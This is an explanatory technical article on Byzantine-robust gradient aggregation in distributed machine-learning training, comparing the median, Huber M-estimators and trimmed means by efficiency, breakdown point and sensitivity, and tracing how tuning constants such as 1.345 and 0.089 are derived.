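# Robustness and efficiency in Byzantine-robust gradient aggregation, and how M-estimator tuning constants are chosen

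## Averaging worker updates, and the two standards an aggregator is judged by

Byzantine-robust gradient aggregation is the study of how to train one machine-learning model on many computers when some may return wrong results. A central server holds the model. The other computers, called workers, each use their own data to compute a proposed change to the model, and the server combines these proposals into a single update. The rule for combining them is called the aggregator, and most systems use the plain average.

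A Byzantine worker is one that may send any update at all; the others are called honest workers. The causes range from broken hardware to poisoned data and deliberate attack. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. The subject largely dates from 2017, when Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed an aggregator named Krum in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. A year later, Dong Yin and colleagues studied two simpler rules, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. Statisticians had faced the same choice since the 1960s, when Peter Huber looked for estimates that lose little precision on good data and remain reliable when some of the data is bad. An aggregator is judged by the same two standards, which conflict.

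### One training round

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, write out the round in its usual form. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method.) The server sends the current model θ, a list of d numbers, to all n workers. Each honest worker draws a small random batch of its data and computes a gradient, a second list of d numbers that gives, for each parameter, how fast the model's error would rise if that parameter increased. It sends the gradient back. Each of the f Byzantine workers sends any d numbers it likes. The server then applies the aggregator A and takes a step of size γ against the result:

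θ_new = θ − γ · A(g₁, …, gₙ)

and the next round begins. Honest gradients differ from one another because each worker saw a different batch. If their spread is σ in some coordinate, the average of n of them has a spread of only σ/√n, which is a good reason to use many workers.

A single bad worker can make the average equal any vector U by sending n·U minus the sum of the other updates. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the same is true of every fixed weighted sum whose weights are all non-zero, so unequal weights do not help. The usual remedy, as *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) describes it, is to replace the average with a robust aggregator such as the median, whose output should stay within an error of order δ = f/n of the honest workers' average.

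*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. These could also be one coordinate of five workers' gradients. Their average is 6.29 and their median is 6.28. If the fourth value is misrecorded as 63.1, the average jumps to 17.65 and the median stays at 6.28. A worker who chose the fourth value deliberately could set the average to any value. For example, sending −25.14 would make the average zero, while the median would be 6.27. Whatever the fourth value is, the median lies between 6.27 and 6.28.

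### Efficiency

An aggregator's efficiency is the variance of the average divided by its own variance, on honest, normally distributed updates in the limit of many workers. The average has an efficiency of 100%, and no unbiased aggregator has lower variance on normal data.

In large samples, the variance of the median is 1/(4np²), where p is the probability density of the updates at their centre. A higher density means the values near the centre are closer together, so the median varies less. For normally distributed updates, p = 1/(σ√(2π)), so the median's variance is πσ²/(2n), compared with σ²/n for the average. The average's variance is therefore 2/π, or about 64%, of the median's.

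Variance is inversely proportional to the number of workers, so the median needs π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as many workers to match the average. It would take 157 workers to match the precision of averaging 100. With 100 workers, the median's typical error is 25% larger than the average's. The 64% efficiency is the limit for many workers, and the median's efficiency is about 74% with three workers and 70% with five. Vlaski, Schroth and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Efficient Aggregation for Distributed Learning*, observe that the literature generally accepted this loss of efficiency as necessary for robustness. They dispute that, since statisticians have long had estimators that lose much less.

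The efficiency figure also assumes a normal distribution. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a skewed example, the density 3/x⁴ for x above 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its median about 1.26, so as workers are added, the sample median converges to 1.26 instead of the mean. The paper also reports training on a set of handwritten digits in which half the examples belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. With no Byzantine worker present, the coordinate-wise median, Krum and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) learned only the two most common classes, because the gradients from the other eight looked like outliers. Large batches make gradient noise nearly normal, at least in ordinary image tasks, so the efficiency figure is reliable there. With small batches or unbalanced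 data, it can greatly overstate the median's accuracy.

### Breakdown point and sensitivity

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad inputs that can move the result without limit. For the average of n values it is 1/n, which goes to zero as n grows. For the median of five values it is 3/5. For large n the median's breakdown point is about 1/2, the highest any rule can reach, because the good inputs have to be the majority.

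This count applies to the workers that report in a given round. If the server hears from only a small random sample of workers, most of that sample may be Byzantine, and then no aggregator helps. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, proved that training can still be robust in that setting if the method also clips the differences between successive gradients, meaning that it limits their length.

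The breakdown point reflects only whether bad inputs can move an estimate arbitrarily far. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, consider this too coarse and propose measuring how many inputs must change to move an estimate by a given amount or, conversely, how far m changed inputs can move it. In the original five measurements, changing one value can move the median by at most 0.03, changing two by at most 0.06, and changing three by any amount. The clean data have a standard deviation of 0.035, so two bad workers out of five can move the median by as much as 1.7 standard deviations without breaking it under the classical definition.

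A finer tool for small contamination is the sensitivity curve: the shift of the estimate caused by one added input, times the sample size, plotted against the value of that input. Bickel and Frühwirth, in *On a Fast, Robust Estimator of the Mode*, write it, for an estimate T and an added value x, as

S(x) = n · [T(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, x) − T(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

For the average, the curve is x minus the average of the other measurements, a straight line that never levels off. Adding 63.1 to the four good measurements gives a value of 56.8 for the average and 0.025 for the median. The median's curve is a step, flat on both sides of the centre, so its value is still 0.025 at x = 6 million.

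The worst-case sensitivity, which statisticians call gross-error sensitivity, is the greatest height of this curve in large samples. If it is infinite, as it is for the average, outliers may do serious damage, as *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) points out. On normal data, the median's sensitivity is σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ, the lowest possible for an estimate of this kind. Multiplying the sensitivity by a small fraction δ of bad inputs gives roughly the shift they can cause. With 10% of the workers Byzantine, all on the same side, this predicts a shift of 0.125σ for the median; the exact large-sample figure is 0.14σ.

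### M-estimators, from the average to the median

Most rules that lie between the two extremes belong to one family. An M-estimator is the value μ that minimises a sum of losses of the residuals,

Σ ρ((xᵢ − μ)/s)

where ρ is the loss and s an estimate of the scale, meaning the spread of the inputs. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives the equivalent condition

Σ ψ((xᵢ − μ)/s) = 0

with ψ the derivative of ρ. The ψ function is the pull of an input at a given distance, and the estimate sits where the pulls cancel.

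With a squared loss, each input's pull on μ is proportional to its distance from μ, and the pulls cancel at the average. With an absolute loss, every input pulls with the same force, so the pulls cancel at the median, where as many inputs lie above μ as below it. Vlaski and colleagues treat aggregation this way and extend it to whole gradients. Using the length of the difference between two vectors as the loss gives the geometric median, and using the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate gives the median of each coordinate.

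Both standards can be read off ψ. In large normal samples the sensitivity curve has the shape of ψ itself, divided by the average slope of ψ, and the efficiency is

(average of ψ′)² / (average of ψ²)

where the averages run over a standard normal variable. The median checks out: its ψ² is always 1, and the average slope of its jump from −1 to +1 is twice the normal density at zero, or 0.798, whose square is 0.637.

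An M-estimator can therefore keep most of the average's precision without its fragility if ψ rises in a straight line near the centre, where honest inputs are, and stops rising further out. The tuning constant c sets the distance at which it stops, in units of the estimated scale. Beyond c, ψ may stay level, so that a very distant input pulls no harder than a moderately distant one, or it may return to zero, so that far inputs have no effect. M-estimators of the second kind are called redescending. With a large c the estimate is nearly the average, and reducing c adds protection but wastes more honest data. The usual values, such as 1.345 for Huber's estimator and 4.685 for Tukey's, come from fixing the efficiency at 95% and solving for c.

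### Why the server must estimate the scale

If every input is multiplied by a thousand, the average and the median both become a thousand times larger, so neither needs a separate estimate of scale. A rule with a cut-off behaves this way only if the cut-off grows in proportion to the data. This is essential in training because gradients differ in size between parameters and change as the model improves. With a fixed cut-off, half the honest workers' values might fall beyond it in one coordinate and none in another.

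The standard deviation, the obvious estimate of scale, fails for the same reason as the average. In Rousseeuw and Hubert's example, the bad value, 63.1, raises it from 0.035 to 25.41. That value is then only 1.79 standard deviations from the average, so a rule that flags anything beyond 2.5 misses it. Because an outlier inflates the standard deviation as it moves away, no value among n can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the average. This limit is 1.79 for five values, and a cut-off of 2.5 can never flag anything with fewer than nine workers.

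The usual replacement is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the inputs' distances from their own median. Here the median is 6.28 and the distances from it are 0.01, 0.06, 0.03, 56.82 and 0, so the MAD is 0.03. The clean data give the same value. Half of a normal population lies within 0.6745σ of its centre, so the MAD of normal data approaches 0.6745σ as the sample grows, and multiplying it by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, gives an estimate of σ. Here that estimate is 0.044, and the bad value lies more than 1,277 times that far from the median.

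The MAD has a breakdown point of one half, like the median, but bad values can still change it. Replacing 6.28 and 6.31 among the five values with two very large ones would triple the MAD from 0.03 to 0.09, and any cut-off set as a multiple of it would triple too. A Byzantine worker can therefore affect an M-estimator both through its own pull on the estimate and by changing the scale. This makes exact results hard to get. Ke and Avella Medina give exact formulas for a known scale, but only upper and lower bounds when the scale is estimated from the same contaminated data.

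### Solving for the estimate

The condition on ψ seldom has a closed solution, because the residuals depend on the μ one is looking for. There is a simple way round this. Write r for a residual in scale units and give each input the weight w = ψ(r)/r. The condition then turns into

μ = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

which is a weighted average. The server starts from the median, computes the weights, takes the weighted average, recomputes the weights around the new value, and continues until the result stops moving. The average is the case in which every weight equals 1.

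Suppose ψ equals r up to two scale units and is constant beyond that. Starting from 6.28, the four good measurements lie within two units and get weight 1. The bad one gets 2/1277.5, or about 0.0016. The weighted average is 6.307, and further rounds don't change it to three decimals. The four good values alone average 6.285, so the bad value still pulls the estimate up by half a scale unit, the most it could do from any distance. The server can also use the weights to see which workers it has largely discounted.

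### Outliers and Byzantine workers

Classical robust statistics was developed to handle measurement errors, such as a slipped decimal point or a faulty instrument. These errors are often large, fall on either side of the true value, and do not depend on the formula the statistician will use. Byzantine workers are harder to handle. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) describes Byzantine failure as a worst-case model with omniscient adversaries. In Blanchard and colleagues' version, Byzantine workers know the aggregator, see the honest updates and may work together.

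An aggregator that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others withstands one Byzantine worker, but two can defeat it by colluding. One sends a vector so remote that it drags the average of all the updates far away, and the other sends a vector at that average. The second vector has the smallest total squared distance to the others, so the aggregator picks it.

An attacker who knows the aggregator will also choose different values. Against a redescending rule, an extreme value has no effect, so the most damaging choice is a value at the distance where ψ is highest. That distance falls among the outer honest updates, so inspecting a single round would not reveal anything unusual.

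Small pushes like these add up over thousands of training rounds. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) contrasts the median's ordinary error on normal data, which is of order 1/√n, with the shift due to contamination, which can be of order 1/n. With one bad worker among 100, the noise from honest workers is 0.125σ per round and the push is 0.0125σ. The push is too small to notice in one round, but it keeps the same direction while the noise changes sign at random. As long as the model moves slowly, the noise averaged over T rounds shrinks to 0.125σ/√T, so it is no larger than the push after 100 rounds and a tenth of the push after 10,000. Ten colluding workers shift the median by 0.14σ, which exceeds the typical noise even in the first round.

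Karimireddy and colleagues proved this formally. If a method ignores which worker sent what in earlier rounds, its error stays at least of order δσ² (divided by the curvature of the training objective) however long it runs, provided there are enough workers. The theorem covers the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and any M-estimator applied afresh each round, whatever its tuning constant. It holds even for strongly convex objectives, the bowl-shaped problems on which ordinary training is easiest. The theorem assumes that the same workers are Byzantine throughout. If the set could change from round to round, the bound would apply to every method.

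Their remedy is worker-side momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. Honest updates then cluster more tightly, which makes it harder to hide a malicious update among them. In a later analysis by Ruan and colleagues, part of the error shrinks as 1/√T and the rest is permanent. The permanent part is proportional to the aggregator's robustness coefficient, a bound on its squared error relative to the honest variance. It has two sources: the noise σ² and heterogeneity, the differences between honest updates that come from workers holding different data. Momentum removes the noise term but not the heterogeneity term, which they proved is unavoidable for methods of this type.

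Their experiments with 17 workers on handwritten digits are consistent with this. When every worker had similar data, each batch was a single example and there was no attack, Krum, the trimmed mean and two kinds of median did much worse than the average if training used no momentum, but about as well if it did. When the workers held very different data, again with no attack, a gap to the average remained with or without momentum.

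## The Huber estimator and the constant 1.345

The Huber estimator treats inputs near the centre as the average does and inputs far away as the median does. Peter Huber proposed it in 1964, and its ψ function was the first of its kind, according to Koller and Mächler (2024), in *Definitions of ψ-Functions Available in Robustbase*, a guide to a robust-statistics package for the programming language R. The loss is quadratic up to the tuning constant c and linear beyond it:

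ρ(r) = r²/2 for |r| ≤ c

ρ(r) = c|r| − c²/2 for |r| > c

where r = (x − μ)/s is an input's distance from the estimate in scale units. The derivative rises in a straight line and then stays level:

ψ(r) = r for |r| ≤ c

ψ(r) = c · sign(r) for |r| > c

In the reweighting procedure, an input within c of the estimate gets weight 1, and an input further out gets weight c/|r|. The loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so the procedure cannot converge to a false solution, whatever its starting value.

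The five measurements used earlier (6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28) have an estimated scale of 0.0445, so c = 1.345 puts the cut-off at 0.06. All five lie within 0.06 of their average, 6.29, so the Huber estimate equals the average. If the fourth value is misrecorded as 63.1, the estimate becomes 6.300. That is 0.015 above the average of the four good values, a shift equal to the cut-off divided by four. Any fourth value above 6.36 gives the same estimate.

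As c shrinks to zero, the Huber estimate approaches the median. With the MAD as the scale, the breakdown point is about one half for every finite c, because each Byzantine worker contributes at most c in absolute value to the estimating equation and an honest majority can always offset that. The breakdown point therefore does not help in choosing c, but c does affect the efficiency and the worst-case sensitivity.

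### The variance formula

In large samples the variance of an M-estimator is

variance = (σ²/n) · E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])²

where E stands for the average over a standard normal variable r. The ratio on the right is the reciprocal of the efficiency.

The formula follows from a short approximation. Take the scale as 1, and let μ be the true centre and m the estimate. By definition the pulls ψ(xᵢ − m) add up to zero. If m is close to μ, each pull is approximately ψ(xᵢ − μ) − (m − μ)ψ′(xᵢ − μ). Setting the sum of these to zero gives

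m − μ ≈ Σ ψ(xᵢ − μ) / Σ ψ′(xᵢ − μ)

The numerator is a sum of n independent terms with mean zero, so its variance is n·E[ψ²]. The denominator is close to n·E[ψ′]. Dividing the numerator's variance by the square of the denominator gives the formula. Estimating the scale with the MAD does not change the limit for symmetric data, because an error in the scale changes the pulls on both sides equally.

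For the Huber estimator on normal data, we can work out each part by hand. Let φ be the standard normal density and Φ(x) the probability that a standard normal value is below x. At c = 1.345, φ(c) = 0.1615 and Φ(c) = 0.9107.

1. The slope ψ′ is 1 inside the cut-off and 0 outside, so E[ψ′] is the probability of falling inside: 2Φ(c) − 1 = 0.8214.
2. Inside the cut-off ψ² = r², which contributes 2Φ(c) − 1 − 2cφ(c) = 0.8214 − 0.4343 = 0.3870.
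3. Outside the cut-off ψ² = c² = 1.809, and 17.86% of normal values fall there. They contribute 1.809 × 0.1786 = 0.3231.
4. Adding the two contributions gives E[ψ²] = 0.7102.
5. The variance factor is 0.7102 / 0.8214² = 1.0526, and its reciprocal, the efficiency, is 95.0%.

A server that uses the Huber estimator with the constant 1.345 needs about 105 honest workers to match the precision of an average over 100, while the median needs 157. Nearly a fifth of the honest values lie beyond the cut-off, but limiting their influence reduces precision only slightly because each one still pulls the estimate toward itself.

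The gain in efficiency comes with a higher worst-case sensitivity. For the Huber estimator, this sensitivity is c/(2Φ(c) − 1) in units of σ, or 1.64σ at c = 1.345.

| c | Efficiency | Worst-case sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (median) | 63.7% | 1.25σ |
| 0.9818 | 90.0% | 1.46σ |
| 1.2 | 93.3% | 1.56σ |
| 1.345 | 95.0% | 1.64σ |
| 1.5 | 96.4% | 1.73σ |
| 2 | 99.0% | 2.10σ |
| ∞ (average) | 100% | no limit |

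Increasing c from 1.345 to 1.4 raises efficiency by only half a percentage point, so the third decimal in 1.345 does not matter in practice. The constants for Tukey's and Talwar's estimators come from the same calculation with a different ψ.

### How 95% became the usual figure

The 95% efficiency target does not follow from the formula. Huber's 1964 paper based c on the expected fraction of bad data. The habit of fixing an efficiency and solving for the constant seems to have spread through software. The usual reference is Holland and Welsch's *Robust Regression Using Iteratively Reweighted Least-Squares* (1977). Its weight functions were part of ROSEPACK, a Fortran library that Holland and Welsch had developed with Virginia Klema at the National Bureau of Economic Research. *A System of Subroutines For Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares Computations* (Coleman, Holland and colleagues,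 1980) described the software, which offered eight weight functions.

The 95% rule was in place by the time the US Army installed ROSEPACK at its Ballistic Research Laboratory. In *Robust Regression*, Grynovicki and Thomas (1983) told the laboratory's analysts that the default constant for each function gives 95% asymptotic efficiency when errors are normal. As an example, they fitted a line to the striking velocity of projectiles against the weight of propellant, using 20 observations that included three outliers. Ordinary least squares gave a slope of −10.58 with the outliers and 152.19 without them. The robust fit kept all 20 observations but gave the outliers weights below 0.4, and its slope was 135.33. It used the Cauchy function, for which the sample program sets the constant to 2.385.

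MATLAB's current documentation for *robustfit* lists the same 2.385, along with 1.345 for Huber, 4.685 for Tukey's biweight and 2.795 for Talwar, and includes Holland and Welsch among its references. A copy of the MATLAB help text at the University of Washington (2005) already justified the defaults by their 95% efficiency. The documentation for SAS (*The ROBUSTREG Procedure*) and EViews (*Background*) credits Holland and Welsch directly.

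Most of these programs fit regression lines, whereas an aggregator estimates a single centre in each coordinate. The constants still apply because the factor E[ψ²]/(E[ψ′])² is the same in both problems. SAS defines its defaults by the efficiency for a single centre.

The 95% figure is therefore a convention that no theorem requires. Someone who would accept 90% efficiency could use 0.9818, and some programs let the user decide. *huber* (Konis, 2023) documents an R function that takes any desired efficiency and returns the matching constant. The choice deserves some thought because, according to SAS, M-estimates usually depend more on the constant than on the weight function.

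*Robust Regression with Data Driven Tuning Parameter* (Wang, Liquet and colleagues, 2025) presents another R package, which picks the constant from the data. This suits a statistician with an unfamiliar error distribution. It is riskier for a server with Byzantine workers, because workers who can already distort the scale would also have some influence over the constant.

A tuning constant also depends on how the formula is written. For 95% efficiency with the Welsch function, MathWorks gives 2.985 and Koller and Mächler give 2.11. The constants differ by a factor of √2 because MathWorks writes the weight as exp(−(r/c)²) and Koller and Mächler write it as exp(−(r/c)²/2).

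The estimate of scale can differ too. According to MathWorks, MATLAB leaves out the smallest deviations when it computes the MAD, one for each coefficient in the model. An aggregator has one coefficient, the centre, so one deviation is dropped. When the fourth of the five measurements is misrecorded as 63.1, this raises the MAD from 0.03 to 0.045, and the cut-off for the constant 1.345 rises by half. MATLAB then multiplies the cut-off by √(1 − h), where h is an input's leverage, or influence on its own fitted value. For n equal workers h is 1/n, which lowers the cut-off by about 11% with five workers and by almost nothing with 100.

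### Choosing c from the fraction of bad inputs

In his own approach, Huber assumed that a known fraction of the inputs comes from an arbitrary distribution and the rest are normal. This fraction, written ε in statistics, corresponds to δ, the fraction of Byzantine workers. He looked for the estimator with the smallest variance under the worst possible contamination, a criterion known as minimax.

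Finding the minimax ψ directly is hard because each candidate ψ has its own worst case. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia (2015) explain that Huber instead looked first for the distribution on which even the best estimator is least precise. That distribution has the least Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can locate the centre of their distribution. The best ψ for it is also the minimax ψ.

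The least informative distribution turns out to be normal in the middle, with tails that fall off exponentially from c outward. Its density is (1 − δ)·exp(−ρ(r))/√(2π), where ρ is Huber's loss. The total probability has to be 1. The middle contributes (1 − δ)(2Φ(c) − 1) and the two tails together contribute (1 − δ)·2φ(c)/c. Setting the sum to 1 and rearranging gives the equation for c:

2φ(c)/c − 2Φ(−c) = δ/(1 − δ)

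The worst variance is also easy to find. The most damaging symmetric contamination lies entirely beyond the cut-off, where each bad input adds c² to the average of ψ² and nothing to the average slope. The variance, as a multiple of σ²/n, is then

[(1 − δ)E[ψ²] + δc²] / [(1 − δ)E[ψ′]]²

Solving the equation for three values of δ gives these constants, with the efficiency of each on clean data and the worst variance it allows:

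| δ | Minimax c | Efficiency with no bad inputs | Worst variance at minimax c | Worst variance at c = 1.345 | Worst variance of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.40 | 95.5% | 1.256 | 1.257 | 1.74 |
| 10% | 1.14 | 92.5% | 1.490 | 1.501 | 1.94 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 87.8% | 2.046 | 2.154 | 2.45 |

Solving the equation for the contamination fraction shows that 1.345 is the optimal constant for 5.8% contamination. Its worst-case variance is less than 1% above the minimum at 10% contamination and 5% above it at 20%. By this standard, a server can use 1.345 with very little loss when the number of Byzantine workers is unknown.

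However, Huber's minimax result assumes that the bad inputs are symmetric about the true centre, so they add noise without pushing the estimate to one side. Byzantine workers can send values that all fall on one side. If 10% of the workers send values far above the rest, and the server knows σ and uses the minimax constant 1.14, the estimate shifts by 0.17σ. With 100 workers, the minimax variance corresponds to a typical error of 0.12σ. Adding workers reduces that error but not the shift, so the shift is larger from about 50 workers onward.

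Huber treated this one-sided error, or bias, as a separate problem, and Loh's lecture slides *Robust statistics* (2023) also list minimax bias and minimax variance as separate topics. If bias is the only concern, the best choice is the median. In *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar allowed asymmetric contamination and looked for estimates that minimise a combined measure of bias and variance, such as the length of a confidence interval that remains valid under contamination.

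When the error includes bias, the best constant c depends on the number of workers as well as on δ, because adding workers reduces variance but not bias. With 100 workers, ten of them pushing in the same direction, and a known scale, the Huber estimator's mean squared error is smallest at a c of about 0.4, far below Huber's 1.14. Using 0.4 instead of 1.14 reduces the typical error by less than a tenth. With more workers at the same δ, the best c moves closer to zero.

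### Choosing an efficiency for combining fitted models

*On Robust Aggregation for Distributed Data* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applies the Huber estimator to distributed computing and lets the user choose its efficiency. Unlike in the training round described earlier, each worker fits a complete model to its own data and sends the server its estimated parameters once, rather than sending gradients over repeated rounds. Each of the n workers holds m data points, for a total of N = nm.

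Before combining the estimates, the server standardises them. Estimates of different parameters are usually correlated, and some are more precise than others. The server multiplies each worker's vector by √m and by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, the table of the parameters' variances and correlations. For honest workers with plenty of data, the resulting coordinates are nearly independent and nearly standard normal. The server then applies the Huber estimator to each coordinate and transforms the answer back. (A cut-off on the length of a whole vector needs a different calculation, which comes later.)

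The normal distribution here comes from applying the central limit theorem to each worker's fit, so the data can have almost any distribution, including yes-or-no outcomes. This gives the efficiency figures a firmer basis than they have for gradients from small batches. Li and colleagues derive the same variance factor as above and suggest choosing c by the desired efficiency: 0.9818 for 90%, 1.345 for 95%, or 1.5 for 96.4%. An earlier method, which averages several quantiles in each coordinate, has a theoretical efficiency of 95.5%, but it reached about 90% in their simulations because it uses a limited number of quantiles in practice.

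The server also needs the covariance matrix, and a Byzantine worker can send a false one. Taking the median of each entry would resist this, but the result might not be a valid covariance matrix, in which case it would have no usable square root. Li and colleagues therefore use the geometric median of the workers' matrices. They proved that this median is a valid covariance matrix if the matrices sent are, and they give a correction for those that are not.

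They also proved that, under two conditions, the combined estimate has an error of order 1/√N, the same rate as if one computer held all the data.

The first is that each worker must hold many more data points than the number of workers. A fit to m points has a systematic error of order 1/m, which averaging over workers does not reduce. The noise in the combined estimate is of order 1/√N, so the systematic error is negligible only if m is large compared with n.

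The second condition is that the number of Byzantine workers, f, becomes negligible relative to √n as the total number of workers, n, grows. Each Byzantine worker can shift the estimate by an amount of order 1/n in standardised units, so together they can shift it by order f/n, which the condition keeps small compared with the noise of order 1/√n. The condition rules out a fixed fraction of attackers, even 1%. The theorem therefore covers only cases where the bias that Huber's minimax result leaves out is too small to matter.

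#### The simulations

Li and colleagues simulated 60, 80 or 100 workers with 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 data points each, and repeated every setting 1,000 times. They estimated two parameters, with true values 2 and 1, in logistic regression (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes) and in linear regression. They measured relative efficiency as the mean squared error of the average divided by that of the Huber estimator. For logistic regression with no attack and c = 1.345, it was between 94.5% and 96.5%, close to the theoretical 95%.

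In the harshest test, two of 60 workers, two of 80, or three of 100 sent −1,000,000 for both parameters. With 60 workers, the average was off by about 33,000. The Huber estimator's mean squared error stayed close to its value without an attack, and its efficiency relative to the average of clean data was between 93.5% and 96.3%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 92% to 95% of repetitions. Results were similar in tests with random false values, reversed signs or corrupted data.

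These figures understate the attack's effect because it pushed the estimate against an existing bias. Logistic regression on a limited sample slightly overestimates the parameters, and the false values pulled them downward. For the first parameter, with 60 workers and 5,000 points each, the average error was +0.0014 without the attack and −0.0015 with it. The attack moved the estimate by 0.0029, more than a third of its standard deviation of 0.0078, but left the size of the error about the same. The error also went from positive to negative in all twelve comparisons between the two logistic tables. The Huber function pulls equally hard in both directions, so false values of +1,000,000 should have pushed the error to about +0.0043. The efficiency for that parameter would then have been near 75%.

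Li and colleagues also tested a way to find the bad workers, in which the server measures how far each worker's standardised estimate is from the combined one and flags any that are farther away than 95% of honest workers would be. This found every worker that sent −1,000,000, but a more careful attacker could avoid it. With two parameters, the test flags distances above 2.45, while a worker's pull on the estimate stops growing at 1.345 in each coordinate. A worker 1.5 units away in both coordinates is 2.12 units away in total, so the test doesn't flag it, even though it pulls as hard as a worker a million units away.

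#### Flight delays, and the limits of a level ψ

The method was then applied to real records of 118.9 million US flights from 29 airlines, with each airline treated as a worker. The model predicted whether a flight would arrive at least 15 minutes late from 23 variables, including the year, month and time of day. Some coefficients differed between the two aggregators. The coefficient for evening departures was 0.633 with the Huber estimate (c = 1.345), meaning that delays were more likely than in the morning, but −0.007 with the average, or almost no effect. The estimated yearly decline in delays was more than four times as steep with the average as with the Huber estimate.

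The test flagged five airlines as contaminated. One was Pacific Southwest Airlines, whose delays fell unusually fast over the years. Li and colleagues suggest this may reflect better scheduling after a hijacking in 1987 and a merger that followed. If so, the airline's figures were correct, and its flights differed from those of other airlines. The test cannot distinguish this kind of heterogeneity from an error or an attack. Five out of 29 is also a lot for a theorem that requires the number of bad workers to be small compared with √29, or about 5.4.

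In their closing remarks, Li and colleagues note a limitation of the Huber function, that it never decreases. They cite a 2008 result by Shevlyakov and colleagues that Huber estimators do not have a finite variance sensitivity, which is roughly a measure of how strongly contamination can inflate an estimate's variance. In the simulations, the workers sending −1,000,000 were plainly wrong and the test identified them every time, yet each still had an influence of 1.345 on the combined estimate. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the Huber function with Tukey's biweight, a redescending function under which such workers would have no effect.

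## The trimmed mean and its trimming fraction

Unlike the Huber estimator, the trimmed mean needs no estimate of scale, because it limits inputs by rank rather than by distance from the centre. In each coordinate, the server sorts the n values, drops the αn smallest and the αn largest, and averages the rest. The trimming fraction α runs from 0, which gives the mean, to just under one half, which gives the median.

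With the five measurements used earlier (6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28) and α = 0.2, the server drops the lowest value, 6.25, and the highest, 6.34, and averages the other three to get 6.287. If the fourth worker sends 63.1 instead of 6.31, the server drops 6.25 and 63.1, and the average becomes 6.297. Any larger value gives the same result, and a hugely negative one gives 6.267, so this worker can move the result only between those two limits.

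The server repeats this separately for every parameter. Suppose the same workers send 0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 for a second parameter. The server drops the first and second workers' values and keeps the fourth worker's 0.1. A worker whose value is extreme for one parameter can therefore still count for the others.

The 63.1 still has some influence, because the server trims it from the top end in place of 6.34, and 6.34 enters the average instead of 6.31. The trimmed mean is therefore not a redescending rule.

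### One number for efficiency and breakdown

If at most αn workers are Byzantine, every value left after trimming is either honest or lies between two honest values. If one more worker is Byzantine, a Byzantine value can stay in the average and move it arbitrarily far. The breakdown point in large samples is therefore α, which also determines the efficiency.

Let q be the point that a standard normal value exceeds with probability α. In large samples, one added input at distance x (in units of σ) shifts the trimmed mean in proportion to

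x/(1 − 2α) for |x| ≤ q

q · sign(x)/(1 − 2α) for |x| > q

This is the sensitivity curve of the Huber estimator with c = q, because 1 − 2α is the probability of falling within q. The two estimators then have the same variance on normal data. With φ the normal density, it is σ²/n multiplied by

[(1 − 2α) − 2qφ(q) + 2αq²] / (1 − 2α)²

The last term in the numerator comes from the values that the server drops, which add to the variance because they determine where the cuts fall.

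| α (also the breakdown point) | Efficiency | Equivalent Huber constant | Worst-case sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 100% | ∞ | no limit |
| 0.05 | 97.4% | 1.645 | 1.83σ |
| 0.089 | 95.0% | 1.35 | 1.64σ |
| 0.1 | 94.3% | 1.28 | 1.60σ |
| 0.2 | 87.4% | 0.84 | 1.40σ |
| 0.3 | 79.9% | 0.52 | 1.31σ |
| 0.4 | 72.0% | 0.25 | 1.27σ |
| 0.5 (median) | 63.7% | 0 | 1.25σ |

The usual Huber constant, 1.345, thus corresponds to α = 0.089. The figures are for many workers, but they are also close for few. With five workers and one value dropped from each end, the exact efficiency is 88.1%, compared with 87.4% in the limit of many workers.

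The Huber estimator, with the MAD as its scale, has an efficiency of 95% and tolerates almost half the workers being Byzantine, whereas a trimmed mean with the same efficiency fails once more than 8.9% of them are. The server also has to drop a whole number of values from each end. With 20 workers, 8.9% is 1.78 values, so a server that rounds down drops one. With 11 workers, it drops none and computes the plain average.

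In exchange, the trimmed mean needs no starting value, no repeated reweighting, and no scale estimate that a Byzantine worker could distort.

### The value 0.0688

*Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization* (Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir, 2023) uses a different α for 95% efficiency, 0.0688, to compare the trimmed mean with other aggregators at equal efficiency. It doesn't derive this value but cites page 35 of *Data Analysis and Regression*, a 1977 textbook by Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey.

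The normal formula does not give 95% for this value:

1. For α = 0.0688, q = 1.485 and φ(q) = 0.1325.
2. The kept values contribute 0.8624 − 0.3934 = 0.4690 to the numerator.
3. The dropped values contribute 0.1376 × 2.205 = 0.3034.
4. The variance factor is 0.7724/0.8624² = 1.038, and its reciprocal is 96.3%.

An efficiency of 95% requires α = 0.089, nearly a third more trimming than α = 0.0688. The value 0.0688 is either an error or the answer to a slightly different question, and the citation does not show which. A trimmed mean with α = 0.0688 is a little more precise than the other rules, but its breakdown point is 6.9% instead of 8.9%. The difference can disappear in small groups. With 20 workers, both fractions round down to trimming one value from each end.

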